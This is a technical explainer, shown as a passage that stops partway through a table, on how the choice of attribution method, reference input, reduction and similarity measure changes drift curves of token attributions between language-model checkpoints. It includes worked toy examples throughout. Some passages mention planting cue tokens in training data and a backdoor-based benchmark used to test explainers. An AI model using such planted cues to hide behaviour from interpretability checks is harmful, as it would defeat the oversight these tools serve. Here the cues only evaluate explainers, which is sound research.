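# How the choice of explainer and similarity measure affects comparisons of token attributions over time

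## What token attributions are and how they are compared between checkpoints

A token attribution is a list of scores, one for each word or piece of a word in a text, for how much that piece mattered to one output of a language model. Researchers use these lists to debug classifiers, to find out whether a model relies on a misleading cue, and to follow a model through training. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, and engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. Different scores for the same sentence at two checkpoints may suggest that the model now reaches its answer differently, but that conclusion depends on the explainer and the similarity measure. The explainer is the full procedure, including its settings, that turns a model and an input into scores. The similarity measure is the formula for how alike two lists of scores are.

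### From a sentence to a list of scores

Suppose a model that labels reviews as positive or negative is given the sentence "I hate the movie". Software first splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads. Here each word is one token, but a rarer word might be split into several. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (384 numbers in the small model MiniLM). Its layers combine these lists to produce logits, one raw score for each possible answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training also uses the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

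The gradient of an output with respect to the embedding of "hate" gives, for each number in the embedding, how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, borrowed the idea from image recognition and tried it on this same sentence. All three of their sentiment models had large gradients at "hate", and the one that processes the sentence in both directions had almost no gradient anywhere else. Gradient×input, a common explainer, multiplies the gradient by the embedding, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as converting a sensitivity into an estimate of importance.

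What should a score for "hate" mean, though? Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the definition most people probably have in mind, which is how much the output would change if the token were absent:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $\ell_y(x)$ is the logit of answer $y$ for the whole sentence, and $\ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$ is the same logit when a blank placeholder replaces token $i$. If the logit for "negative" is 3.1 on the full sentence and 0.4 when a blank replaces "hate", the score of "hate" is $3.1 - 0.4 = 2.7$.

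Gradients measure something slightly different from deletion, because they describe the effect of an infinitesimal change to the input, while deleting a word is a large change. The two agree only if the output changes roughly linearly as the word is removed, and nothing in ordinary training makes a model behave that way. Li and colleagues found a mismatch with a longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Their simplest model had high scores only in the second clause. Yet it labelled the whole sentence very negative, and it labelled the second clause positive when given that clause alone. So the model was relying on "I hate the movie" even though the scores there were low. Researchers would call this attribution unfaithful because it did not reflect what the output depended on.

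### From scores to a drift curve

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) compares attributions over time on a fixed set of 500 validation examples (the probe set), so that differences in scores cannot come from differences in sentences. Dhayalkar fine-tuned DistilBERT and MiniLM for five epochs (passes through the training data) on movie-review sentiment and, separately, on judging whether a sentence answers a question. Dhayalkar computed gradient×input scores on every probe example for the checkpoint at each epoch.

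Raw scores can be negative, and their overall size can grow or shrink as training goes on. The next step therefore takes absolute values and divides by the total, which leaves each token with a share:

$$\tilde{E}_t(x)_j = \frac{|E_t(x)_j|}{\sum_k |E_t(x)_k| + \varepsilon}$$

$E_t(x)_j$ is the raw score of token $j$ in input $x$ at checkpoint $t$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The drift of one input between successive checkpoints is one minus the similarity $\rho$ of its two attributions, and the drift of the model is the average over the probe set $P$:

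$$d_t(x) = 1 - \rho\big(\tilde{E}_t(x), \tilde{E}_{t-1}(x)\big), \qquad D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} d_t(x)$$

The drift curve is $D_t$ plotted against $t$. Dhayalkar used Spearman correlation as $\rho$. Spearman correlation depends only on the tokens' ranking by importance, while cosine similarity, which Dhayalkar called a "drop-in alternative", depends on the scores themselves.

Some made-up numbers for "I hate the movie" make it easier to see what these steps keep and what they throw away.

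| | I | hate | the | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, epoch 2 | 0.10 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Raw score, epoch 3 | −0.32 | 2.40 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Share, epoch 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Share, epoch 3 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The division removed the doubling in the total size of the raw scores, and the absolute values removed the sign changes in "I" and "the". Only a small shift between two filler words remains, but it is enough to swap their ranks. Drift is one minus the similarity, so a Spearman correlation of 0.8 gives a drift of 0.2, while a cosine similarity of 0.998 gives a drift of 0.002, about a hundred times smaller. With the signs kept, the cosine drift would be about 0.05.

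Dividing by the total doesn't change the drift in this calculation, because Spearman correlation and cosine similarity both ignore overall scale. The division matters when a researcher reads the shares directly. Dhayalkar also does this with a planted cue, a marker token inserted into the training data so that its link to the label is known.

### The analyst's choices

Almost every step in this procedure has an alternative that other researchers prefer, beginning with the output to explain. An analyst can take the gradient of a logit, a probability or the loss. (Dhayalkar's wording, gradient×input "for the gold label", could mean either of the first two.) *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared logits with probabilities on two-class text models and found that the choice mattered only for Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from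 an "empty" reference input to the real one. The classifiers in that paper turn a single logit into a probability $p$, so switching from logit to probability multiplies every gradient at a given input by the same factor, $p(1-p)$, which cancels when shares are compared. Integrated Gradients averages over points where this factor differs, so it does not cancel.

The choice of explainer can matter far more. Bastings and colleagues show an example in which three explainers score the same film-review sentence for the same BERT model (a widely used text model). The token "eastwood" gets the highest score in the sentence from the size of the gradient, the lowest from gradient×input, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected the model of relying on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

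Integrated Gradients also needs a reference input, and papers disagree about which one to use. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, recommends an embedding of all zeros for text, though it acknowledges that this corresponds to no valid input. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask token, because models like BERT are trained to replace it with real words. The padding token has an untrained embedding, which could lie close to some words and far from others. Madsen and colleagues object more broadly that the common reference inputs lie outside the training data, so the model's output on them is extrapolation. They have a stake in the argument because they work at Guide Labs, a company that trains models on masked text to avoid this problem, but the objection applies to any model that wasn't trained on text with blanks. Which reference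 works better can depend on the dataset. When Bastings and colleagues planted single-token cues in training data, Integrated Gradients on BERT ranked the cue first in 71% of short film-review sentences with the mask token as reference and in 79% with the padding token. On long film reviews, it did so in 99% of cases with the mask token and 28% with the padding token.

Attributions also depend on the reduction, the rule that turns a token's few hundred gradient values into one score. Positive and negative values can cancel in a sum or a mean, but not in a norm (the length of the vector). Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how well the scores of an English sentence match those of the corresponding words in its translations. Gradient×input had an average correlation of 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the norm. They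 treat this as a test of faithfulness, which seems generous, since a score that tracked only how common a word is might also match across translations. But the difference between 0.06 and 0.72 is strong evidence that the choice of reduction can greatly change an attribution.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also compared attributions between checkpoints, but made nearly every choice differently from Dhayalkar. They used prompts where an early checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, had disobeyed an instruction, and followed the model through twelve later checkpoints of its post-training. Their explainer was AttnLRP, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer by fixed rules.

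| Choice | Dhayalkar | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe set | 500 validation examples | Prompts the early checkpoint got wrong |
| Output explained | Gold label | Logit of the wrong token minus logit of the right one |
| Explainer | Gradient×input | AttnLRP |
| Sign | Dropped | Kept |
| Scaling | Divide by the total | Divide by the largest score, special tokens left out |
| Comparison | Spearman, token by token | Scores by part of the prompt |

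Tan and colleagues keep the sign of each score, which shows whether a token supports the correct continuation (negative) or counts against it (positive). They found that scores grew more negative over training, most of all between steps 1,000 and 2,000, a shift that absolute values would have obscured. They left out special tokens, such as the marker that opens every text, because these often receive a disproportionate share of the score whatever the sentence is about. Their probe set consists of inputs that an early checkpoint got wrong. Later checkpoints will tend to look better on such inputs even if nothing systematic has changed, so some of the early shift may come from how the inputs were chosen.

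*LAMDA* (2025), a study of software that detects malicious Android apps, shows how much the similarity measure can matter. It scores app features instead of words, but the comparison has the same form. Two measures were applied to the same scores from one month to the next. The Jaccard distance between the sets of the 100 most important features, which is higher when the sets share fewer features, was close to 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The Kendall distance, which compares rankings, was only moderate.

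Definitions of drift differ in what they average over. Dhayalkar averages over inputs at one moment, which shows when attributions change but not for which sentences. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) defines drift for a single input as the average distance between its attributions at consecutive checkpoints, using any distance measure the analyst chooses. This identifies unstable sentences but loses the timing of the changes. Both definitions compare only neighbouring checkpoints. If the scores for "I hate the movie" shift slightly in the same direction every epoch, both kinds of drift stay low, even though the last attribution may look nothing like the first.

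### What a change in scores can mean

Dhayalkar concluded that the evidence the models rely on had stabilised at epoch 3 in every run, using a rule that marks where the drift curve settles at a low level. The central question is whether this conclusion would hold with a different explainer or similarity measure. Dhayalkar acknowledges that the results "characterize stabilization with respect to a given explainer". *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva, 2026) gives some reason to expect that broad findings would hold and finer ones would not. It compared the words that matter when a language model predicts the next word with those that matter when its internal states predict a reader's brain activity. The most important words for the two tasks barely overlapped under gradient×input, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, which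 averages over noisy copies of the input. But an oscillating pattern in one Llama model disappeared with SmoothGrad. The comparison is between tasks, not checkpoints, so it is only suggestive here.

When the scores change, the most interesting explanation is that the model now depends on different tokens. At epoch 1 it may have treated "movie" as evidence of a negative review, because the word happened to be common in negative training reviews, and by epoch 3 it may have learned to use "hate" instead. If so, replacing "movie" with "film" should change the output at epoch 1 but hardly change it at epoch 3. Steady accuracy does not rule this out. Madsen and colleagues point out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input.

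It is also possible that the explainer reacted to something that has no bearing on the answers. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, have a short proof that this can happen. Take a classifier with logits $f_i(x)$ and add the same function $g(x)$ to all of them. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so every probability stays exactly as it was, on every input, and so does the loss. The gradient of each logit, however, becomes

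$$\nabla \tilde{f}_i(x) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x),$$

and since $g$ can be any smooth function, the new gradient can be almost anything. Two checkpoints could therefore agree on every probability and still show high drift. Whether ordinary fine-tuning adds much of such a $g$ is another matter, and Srinivas and Fleuret themselves wonder why gradients look as orderly in practice as they do. An analyst can avoid this particular trap by explaining the probability, the loss or, like Tan and colleagues, a difference between two logits, because $g$ then cancels.

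The scores may also have barely changed, with the measure exaggerating a small difference. In the made-up example, "I" and "the" traded only three hundredths of the total, yet the Spearman drift was 0.2. Real sentences leave more room for this. The film-review sentences in Bastings and colleagues' data average 20 tokens, and if most of those have scores near zero, their order can change from one epoch to the next while "hate" stays on top. Computing a second measure from the same stored scores takes almost no extra work and would reveal the problem. Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness, because a single dominant token can keep it close to 1 even when the order of all the other tokens changes.

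## Why explainers give different scores for the same model

Explainers give different scores mainly because they measure the effects of different changes to the input, such as a very small change to a word's embedding or the removal of the word. Two standard explainers can therefore show opposite trends for the same token between the same two checkpoints.

### The formulas

Let $f(x)$ be the output to explain, such as one logit, and let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$. For simplicity, we first treat each embedding as a single number. The reference input is $x'$.

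| Explainer | Score of token $i$ | Intended question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $\dfrac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$ | How fast does the output change if the embedding changes slightly? |
| Gradient×input | $x_i \, \dfrac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$ | How much does the token contribute, if that rate holds all the way down to zero? |
| Integrated Gradients | $(x_i - x'_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 \dfrac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$ | How much of the change in output between the reference and the real input comes from this token? |
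| SmoothGrad | $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\!\left[\dfrac{\partial f(x + \xi)}{\partial x_i}\right]$ | How fast does the output change on average in the area around the input? |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | $x_i \, \dfrac{\partial^{g} f(x)}{\partial x_i}$ | What share of the output reaches this token when fixed rules pass it back through the layers? |

In SmoothGrad, $\xi$ is random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The name covers more than one procedure. The formula above averages plain gradients, while Proietti and colleagues average Integrated Gradients scores over five noisy copies of the input, with five points on each path. They use 20 points for ordinary Integrated Gradients, so either the noise or the smaller number of points could have made an oscillating pattern in their Llama model disappear under SmoothGrad.

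LRP divides the output among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each unit fed in, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that a common version of LRP is equivalent to gradient×input with the slope $\phi'(z)$ of each unit's activation function $\phi$ replaced by the ratio $\phi(z)/z$. The superscript $g$ in the last row marks this modified gradient. For the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the ratio and the slope are equal, so LRP and gradient×input give identical scores. For the S-shaped function tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, which brings LRP closer to Integrated Gradients.

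That proof doesn't cover units that multiply activations together, as attention does in a transformer, so LRP for language models needs extra rules. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLRP, which Tan and colleagues used on the Olmo checkpoints, as gradient×input with manual changes to the backward pass. Such rules can make scores depend on how a network computes its answer as well as on the answer itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an example of two small networks that produce the same output for every input but get different LRP scores. In principle, then, LRP could show drift between two checkpoints that compute exactly the same function, while the first four explainers in the table could not, because a gradient depends only on the function.

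### Where the formulas coincide

Software cannot evaluate the integral in Integrated Gradients exactly, so it adds up gradients at $m$ points along the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $m = 1$, the only point is the real input. If the reference is also zero, the formula becomes $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, so gradient×input is Integrated Gradients with a zero reference and a single step.

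More steps make no difference for a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. The gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ at every point on the path, so both explainers give $w_i x_i$, which is also how much the output falls when $x_i$ is set to zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for any nonlinear model, none of the methods they compared can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of features, because one number per feature cannot describe how features interact.

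Even for a linear model, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give $w_i$, without the factor $x_i$. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investor who puts \$100,000 into one investment and \$1,000 into another, and whose capital in ten years will be $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first contributes \$105,000 to the final sum and the second only \$10,000. Both rankings are correct, but for words the contribution is usually the relevant measure, since a sentence either contains "hate" or doesn't, and the word can't be increased by a small amount.

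### A small model with opposite trends

Now take a model with one curved part:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tanh(w x_1) + 0.5\, x_2$$

The function tanh rises steeply near zero and flattens as it approaches 1. Both tokens have the value 1, and the reference input is 0. Between two checkpoints, training changes only $w$, from 0.5 to 3.

The slope of $\tanh(w x_1)$ is $w(1 - \tanh^2(w x_1))$. Gradient×input therefore gives token 1 a score of $0.5 \times (1 - 0.462^2) = 0.393$ at the first checkpoint and $3 \times (1 - 0.995^2) = 0.030$ at the second. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope over the whole path from 0 to 1, which simply recovers the height of the curve:

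$$\int_0^1 w\left(1 - \tanh^2(w\alpha)\right) d\alpha = \tanh(w)$$

That is 0.462 at the first checkpoint and 0.995 at the second. Token 2 enters linearly, so every explainer gives it 0.5 both times.

| Score of token 1 | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 3$ | Trend | Token ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.393 | 0.030 | Falls | Token 2, both times |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.462 | 0.995 | Rises | Token 2, then token 1 |
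| LRP | 0.462 | 0.995 | Rises | Token 2, then token 1 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.384 | 0.310 | Falls | Token 2, both times |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.356 | 0.483 | Rises | Token 2, both times |

Under gradient×input, token 1 loses nearly all its importance and the order of the tokens stays the same. Under Integrated Gradients its importance more than doubles and the order reverses. With Dhayalkar's Spearman measure, the drift would be 0 in the first case and 2, the largest possible value, in the second. (Cosine drift would be larger for gradient×input, 0.18 against 0.06, so even the answer to "which explainer shows more change?" depends on the similarity measure.)

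Both explainers' scores are calculated correctly. If $x_1$ drops by a tenth, the output falls by 0.040 at the first checkpoint but only 0.004 at the second, because the curve is nearly flat there. If $x_1$ drops to zero, the output falls by 0.462 at the first checkpoint and 0.995 at the second. The model has become less sensitive to small changes in token 1 and more dependent on its presence. Integrated Gradients is the better choice here for finding out whether the model uses the word. Its scores also match the effect of deletion exactly, but only because the two tokens don't interact.

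The two SmoothGrad rows differ only in the amount of noise, yet one shows a falling trend and the other a rising one. With wide noise, some of the noisy copies of the input land on the steep part of the curve, where the second checkpoint has a much larger slope.

This flattening, or saturation, was one of the original arguments for Integrated Gradients. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses Integrated Gradients rather than plain gradients to find the tokens behind a model's untruthful or toxic answers, because a token's gradient can shrink when the model is confident, even if the token is essential to the decision. Saturation matters more in comparisons over time than on a fixed model, because training usually makes a model more confident. Dividing by the total would remove saturation if it affected all tokens equally, but in the example it affects only one.

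The number of steps can also distort the trend. With five steps, the sum above gives token 1 a score of 0.451 at the first checkpoint, close to the correct 0.462, but 0.697 instead of 0.995 at the second. With 20 steps the second score is 0.921. The error grows over training because the curve gets sharper. It can be detected by adding up the Integrated Gradients scores, which should equal $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. At the second checkpoint the five-step scores add up to 1.197, but the true difference is 1.495. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends this test and reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues use five steps in their language-model experiments. Five may be enough, because the placement of the points also matters. In the example, placing one point in the middle of each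 of the five steps, rather than at its end, gives token 1 the correct score of 0.995 at the second checkpoint.

General principles can justify a choice of explainer, but only to readers who accept those principles. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* derives Integrated Gradients from properties proposed as requirements for any attribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to its uniqueness claims, and they give corrected versions with different sets of properties. The original paper also includes an example where the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the reference is zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each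 input half. Both sets of scores add up correctly, and the paper acknowledges that preferring one over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

### The reference input

Changing only the reference input can reverse a trend. In the tanh model, Integrated Gradients with a reference $r$ gives token 1 the score $\tanh(w) - \tanh(wr)$. If the analyst replaces the zero reference with a padding token whose embedding is 0.5, token 1 scores 0.217 at the first checkpoint and 0.090 at the second, while token 2 scores 0.25 at both. Token 1's score falls and the order stays the same, as with gradient×input. The score falls because, by the second checkpoint, most of the curve's rise is between 0 and 0.5, which the integration path no longer covers.

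Completeness means that the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, and training can change the second term as easily as the first. A checkpoint may process the real sentence exactly as the previous checkpoint did and still get different scores because its output for the empty text has changed. Recording $f(x')$ at every checkpoint would show this change and take very little extra computation.

Each common reference has a weakness. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies the zero embedding by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. That is plausible for embeddings trained from scratch on one task, but less obviously true of a pretrained model after a few epochs of fine-tuning. The mask token gets a meaning from pretraining, but ordinary fine-tuning data contain no masks, so the layers above the embedding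 can change in ways that make the model's response to a mask meaningless. The padding token is a worse reference because even pretraining doesn't give its embedding a meaning.

A zero reference is also a problem because the location of zero is arbitrary. BERT adds a word embedding to a position embedding before its first layer. If we add a constant vector $c$ to every word embedding and subtract it from every position embedding, the model computes exactly what it did before, and its gradients stay the same. But gradient×input scores change, because they multiply the gradients by the shifted word embeddings. Integrated Gradients scores with a zero reference change too. With the mask token as reference they don't, because the mask embedding also shifts by $c$ and $x - x'$ stays the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits, using two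 networks that differ only in whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. Gradient×input and zero-reference Integrated Gradients gave different attributions for the two networks, but plain gradients and Integrated Gradients with a black image as reference gave the same attributions for both.

Recent papers use different references. Proietti and colleagues (2026) use the zero embedding for models of one to seven billion parameters, while Nguyen and colleagues allow either a zero or a mask embedding. Many current language models are trained only to predict the next word and usually have no mask token, so a mask embedding is usually not an option for them. Madsen and colleagues train on masked text, but that doesn't help someone who wants to study an existing model.

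Arora and colleagues use a second real text as the reference instead of an empty one. Their gradient×input multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two texts' internal values, and their Integrated Gradients follows the path between them. When these methods are applied to input tokens, with "I love the movie" as the reference for "I hate the movie", every shared word scores exactly zero and "hate" receives the whole difference. The scores then explain only why the model gave this output rather than the one it gives for the reference. However, both texts are plausible inputs, and the same pair can be used at every checkpoint.

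### From a vector to one score

For a real embedding the formulas give hundreds of values per token, so the scores also depend on the reduction. For gradient×input the natural choice is the dot product, which multiplies each number in the embedding $e$ by the matching number in the gradient $G$ and adds up the results. The main alternative is an L2 norm, applied either to the gradient alone or to the list of products:

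$$G \cdot e = \sum_k G_k e_k, \qquad \lVert G \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k G_k^2}, \qquad \lVert G \odot e \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k (G_k e_k)^2}$$

The dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding estimates the effect of shrinking the whole embedding to zero, and it can be positive or negative. The norm of the gradient measures how strongly the output could react to a small change in the most effective direction, whether or not the embedding points in that direction.

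Take a token with the two-number embedding $(1, 1)$. If its gradient goes from $(2, -2)$ to $(2, 2)$ between checkpoints, the norm is 2.83 both times, while the dot product goes from 0 to 4. If the gradient instead goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(5, -4)$, the dot product is 1 both times, and the norm goes from 1 to 6.4. So neither reduction is simply the more sensitive one, and each can miss a change that the other picks up. (With this embedding the two norms are equal. In general they differ, and the norm of the products also depends on the choice of axes for the embedding space, which the other two don't.)

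This may explain much of the gap that Zaman and Belinkov found between means and norms. A mean is a dot product divided by the number of embedding dimensions, so its positive and negative terms can cancel and leave a small value that is easily changed. The norm is more stable, but it doesn't distinguish a token that counts against the answer from one that supports it.

Nguyen and colleagues add up the components of Integrated Gradients for each token and keep the sign, because their method has to separate tokens that favour a good answer from tokens that favour a bad one. A sum also preserves completeness, which Proietti and colleagues cite as a reason for adding token scores to get word scores. Taking absolute values before adding can change a word's score. If its two tokens score 0.6 and −0.5, their sum is 0.1, but the sum of their absolute values is 1.1.

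### Drift without any change in predictions

The choice of output can create drift of its own. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit $f_i$ changes the logit gradients but no probability, and the formula for softmax shows why. Softmax raises $e$ to each logit and divides by the total:

$$\tilde{p}_i = \frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{f_i}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i$$

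The factor $e^g$ cancels for every input. Each logit gradient gains an extra $\nabla g$, but the gradient of the loss stays the same, as Srinivas and Fleuret show by writing it out:

$$\nabla \ell_i = -\nabla f_i + \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

The shift adds $-\nabla g + \sum_j p_j \nabla g$ to this, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the tanh model, with $w = 0.5$, gives the logit for "negative", and the logit for "positive" is 0. The probability of "negative" is then 72%. If a later checkpoint subtracts $0.5\,x_2$ from both logits, every probability stays the same on every input. But the "negative" logit is now just $\tanh(0.5\,x_1)$, so token 2, which was the most important token, gets a score of zero. This happens even with Integrated Gradients, because the logit it explains has changed, although the difference between the two logits has not.

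*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied this idea to VGG19, an image classifier. After the alteration, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image whatever the predicted class, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change. The alteration was deliberate, so to claim that ordinary training causes this kind of drift, one would need a reason why training would change $g$.

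One possible reason, suggested by Srinivas and Fleuret, is that logits also encode how typical an input is of its class, which has no direct bearing on the choice between classes. They tested this by training image classifiers to encode typicality better or worse. A model trained to encode it worse still classified 74.87% of images correctly, against 78.01% for the standard model, but its gradients were the poorest guide to which pixels could be removed safely. A model trained to encode it better had more useful gradients than the standard model, despite a lower accuracy of 72.20%. Training can therefore change how useful gradients are without a matching change in accuracy. If the same holds for text, logit attributions could drift as a model changes how it encodes what is typical of a film review, even if its classifications stay the same. Nobody seems to have measured how much this contributes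 during ordinary fine-tuning.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients, but *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that on images, both gradient-based methods and Integrated Gradients located a known cue better when they explained logits. A difference between two logits is a sensible compromise, and recent work on language models has largely moved to outputs that stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount. Arora and colleagues use a difference between logits, Nguyen and colleagues use a difference between log-probabilities, and Proietti and colleagues use the loss.

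These outputs rule out only changes that leave the probabilities exactly equal. Srinivas and Fleuret also describe a fine ripple that barely alters the loss but greatly alters its gradient. Adding $0.01 \sin(1000\,x_1)$ to the tanh model changes the output by at most 0.01 but raises token 1's gradient×input score by 5.6. The Integrated Gradients score rises by only 0.008, because the ups and downs cancel along the path. Trained networks need not contain ripples this extreme. A more practical worry is noise from training, which can dominate the scores on examples where the model is confident and correct, because the loss and its gradient are both close to zero there. Dividing by the total then scales this noise up to the same total as any other example's scores. Late in fine-tuning, when most examples are easy, that could look like a real change in the evidence.

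### Explainers as local approximations

A common framework for most of these explainers comes from Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$, usually linear, that imitates the complicated model $f$ near one input $x_0$. (This $g$ has nothing to do with the shift above.) "Near" means a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, a rule for generating altered versions of the input. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average error over the neighbourhood:

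$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

For the gradient-based explainers, the error $\ell$ is the squared difference between the gradients of $f$ and $g$. A linear model has a constant gradient, and the constant with the smallest average squared distance from a set of values is their mean. The weights of the best linear imitation are therefore the average gradient of $f$ over the neighbourhood. If the altered inputs are $x_0$ plus Gaussian noise, this average is SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero. If they are $x_0$ multiplied by a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the result is Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, which includes an extra factor of $x_0$ because the framework takes gradients with respect to the multiplier. If the multiplier is instead drawn only from numbers just below 1, the result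 is gradient×input. Deletion also fits the framework, with a neighbourhood in which one feature at a time is missing.

On this view, the explainers in the tanh example disagree because they use different neighbourhoods. This would also explain why the width of the noise mattered so much, since changing $\sigma$ changes the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues exclude LRP from the framework because its scores depend on how a network implements its function. They also exclude unsigned scores, because a model made of absolute values can never reproduce a negative weight. Dhayalkar's shares and all norms are unsigned, so the framework covers those scores only up to the step that removes the sign.

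Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns a single explanation across different neighbourhoods. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple kind can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least $d$. To prove this, they take the points on a line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation does worst. These points form a neighbourhood, and the explanation's worst error there is at least $d$ because no model of the simple kind has a smaller worst-case error over all inputs.

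The second checkpoint of the tanh model shows the trade-off, because no single slope is accurate for both small changes to token 1 and its deletion. A slope of 0.030 is accurate for small changes, but it predicts that deleting the token lowers the output by 0.030, when the true figure is 0.995. A slope of 0.995 is accurate for deletion, but it predicts that reducing the token by a tenth lowers the output by 0.0995, when the true figure is 0.004.

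The theorem is easy to over-read. It does not make all explainers equally good, because once an analyst has chosen a neighbourhood there is a best explanation for it. Nor does it mean that two explainers must disagree on a given sentence. The bad neighbourhood in the proof may stretch to an input unlike any real text, and the bound applies to the worst error there, not the average. If the model is itself linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem has no force. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that common explanations tell a user little about an arbitrary model but become informative if the model is known to be simple or robust. (There are stronger impossibility results about inferring a model's behaviour from attributions.)

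The 'best' explainer can depend on the test used to compare them. Han and colleagues trained a small network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. Deletion, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients did best when those features were set to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added instead. A study that validates its explainer by deleting words therefore favours the first group.

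Han and colleagues propose choosing an explainer that recovers the true model whenever that model is simple enough. For a linear model with continuous inputs, this means returning the weights $w_i$. The plain gradient does this, but gradient×input and Integrated Gradients fail the test because they return $w_i x_i$. Ancona and colleagues, however, consider $w_i x_i$ the better explanation, for the reason the investment example illustrates. Ancona and colleagues' argument seems stronger when the question is which words a model relied on.

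The framework fits text awkwardly because words are discrete, and Han and colleagues conclude that none of the eight explainers they studied suits discrete data. The formulas still work on embeddings, which are continuous, but the points halfway between zero and the embedding of "hate" don't correspond to any word. A neighbourhood made of real substitutions, such as "dislike" or "love" in place of "hate", would come closer to what people mean when they ask what a model relies on. The analyst would also have to specify which substitutions count and keep that list fixed across checkpoints.

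## What each similarity measure counts as a change

The same stored scores for the same two checkpoints can give a drift of 1.25 with Spearman correlation and 0.005 with cosine similarity. Each measure is insensitive to some differences between attributions, so a drift curve shows only the kinds of change that affect its measure.

### The formulas

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of token $i$ at two checkpoints, in a sentence of $n$ tokens.

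| Measure | Formula | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | $1 - \dfrac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$ | Any that keep the tokens in the same order |
| Kendall correlation | $\dfrac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$ | Any that keep the tokens in the same order |
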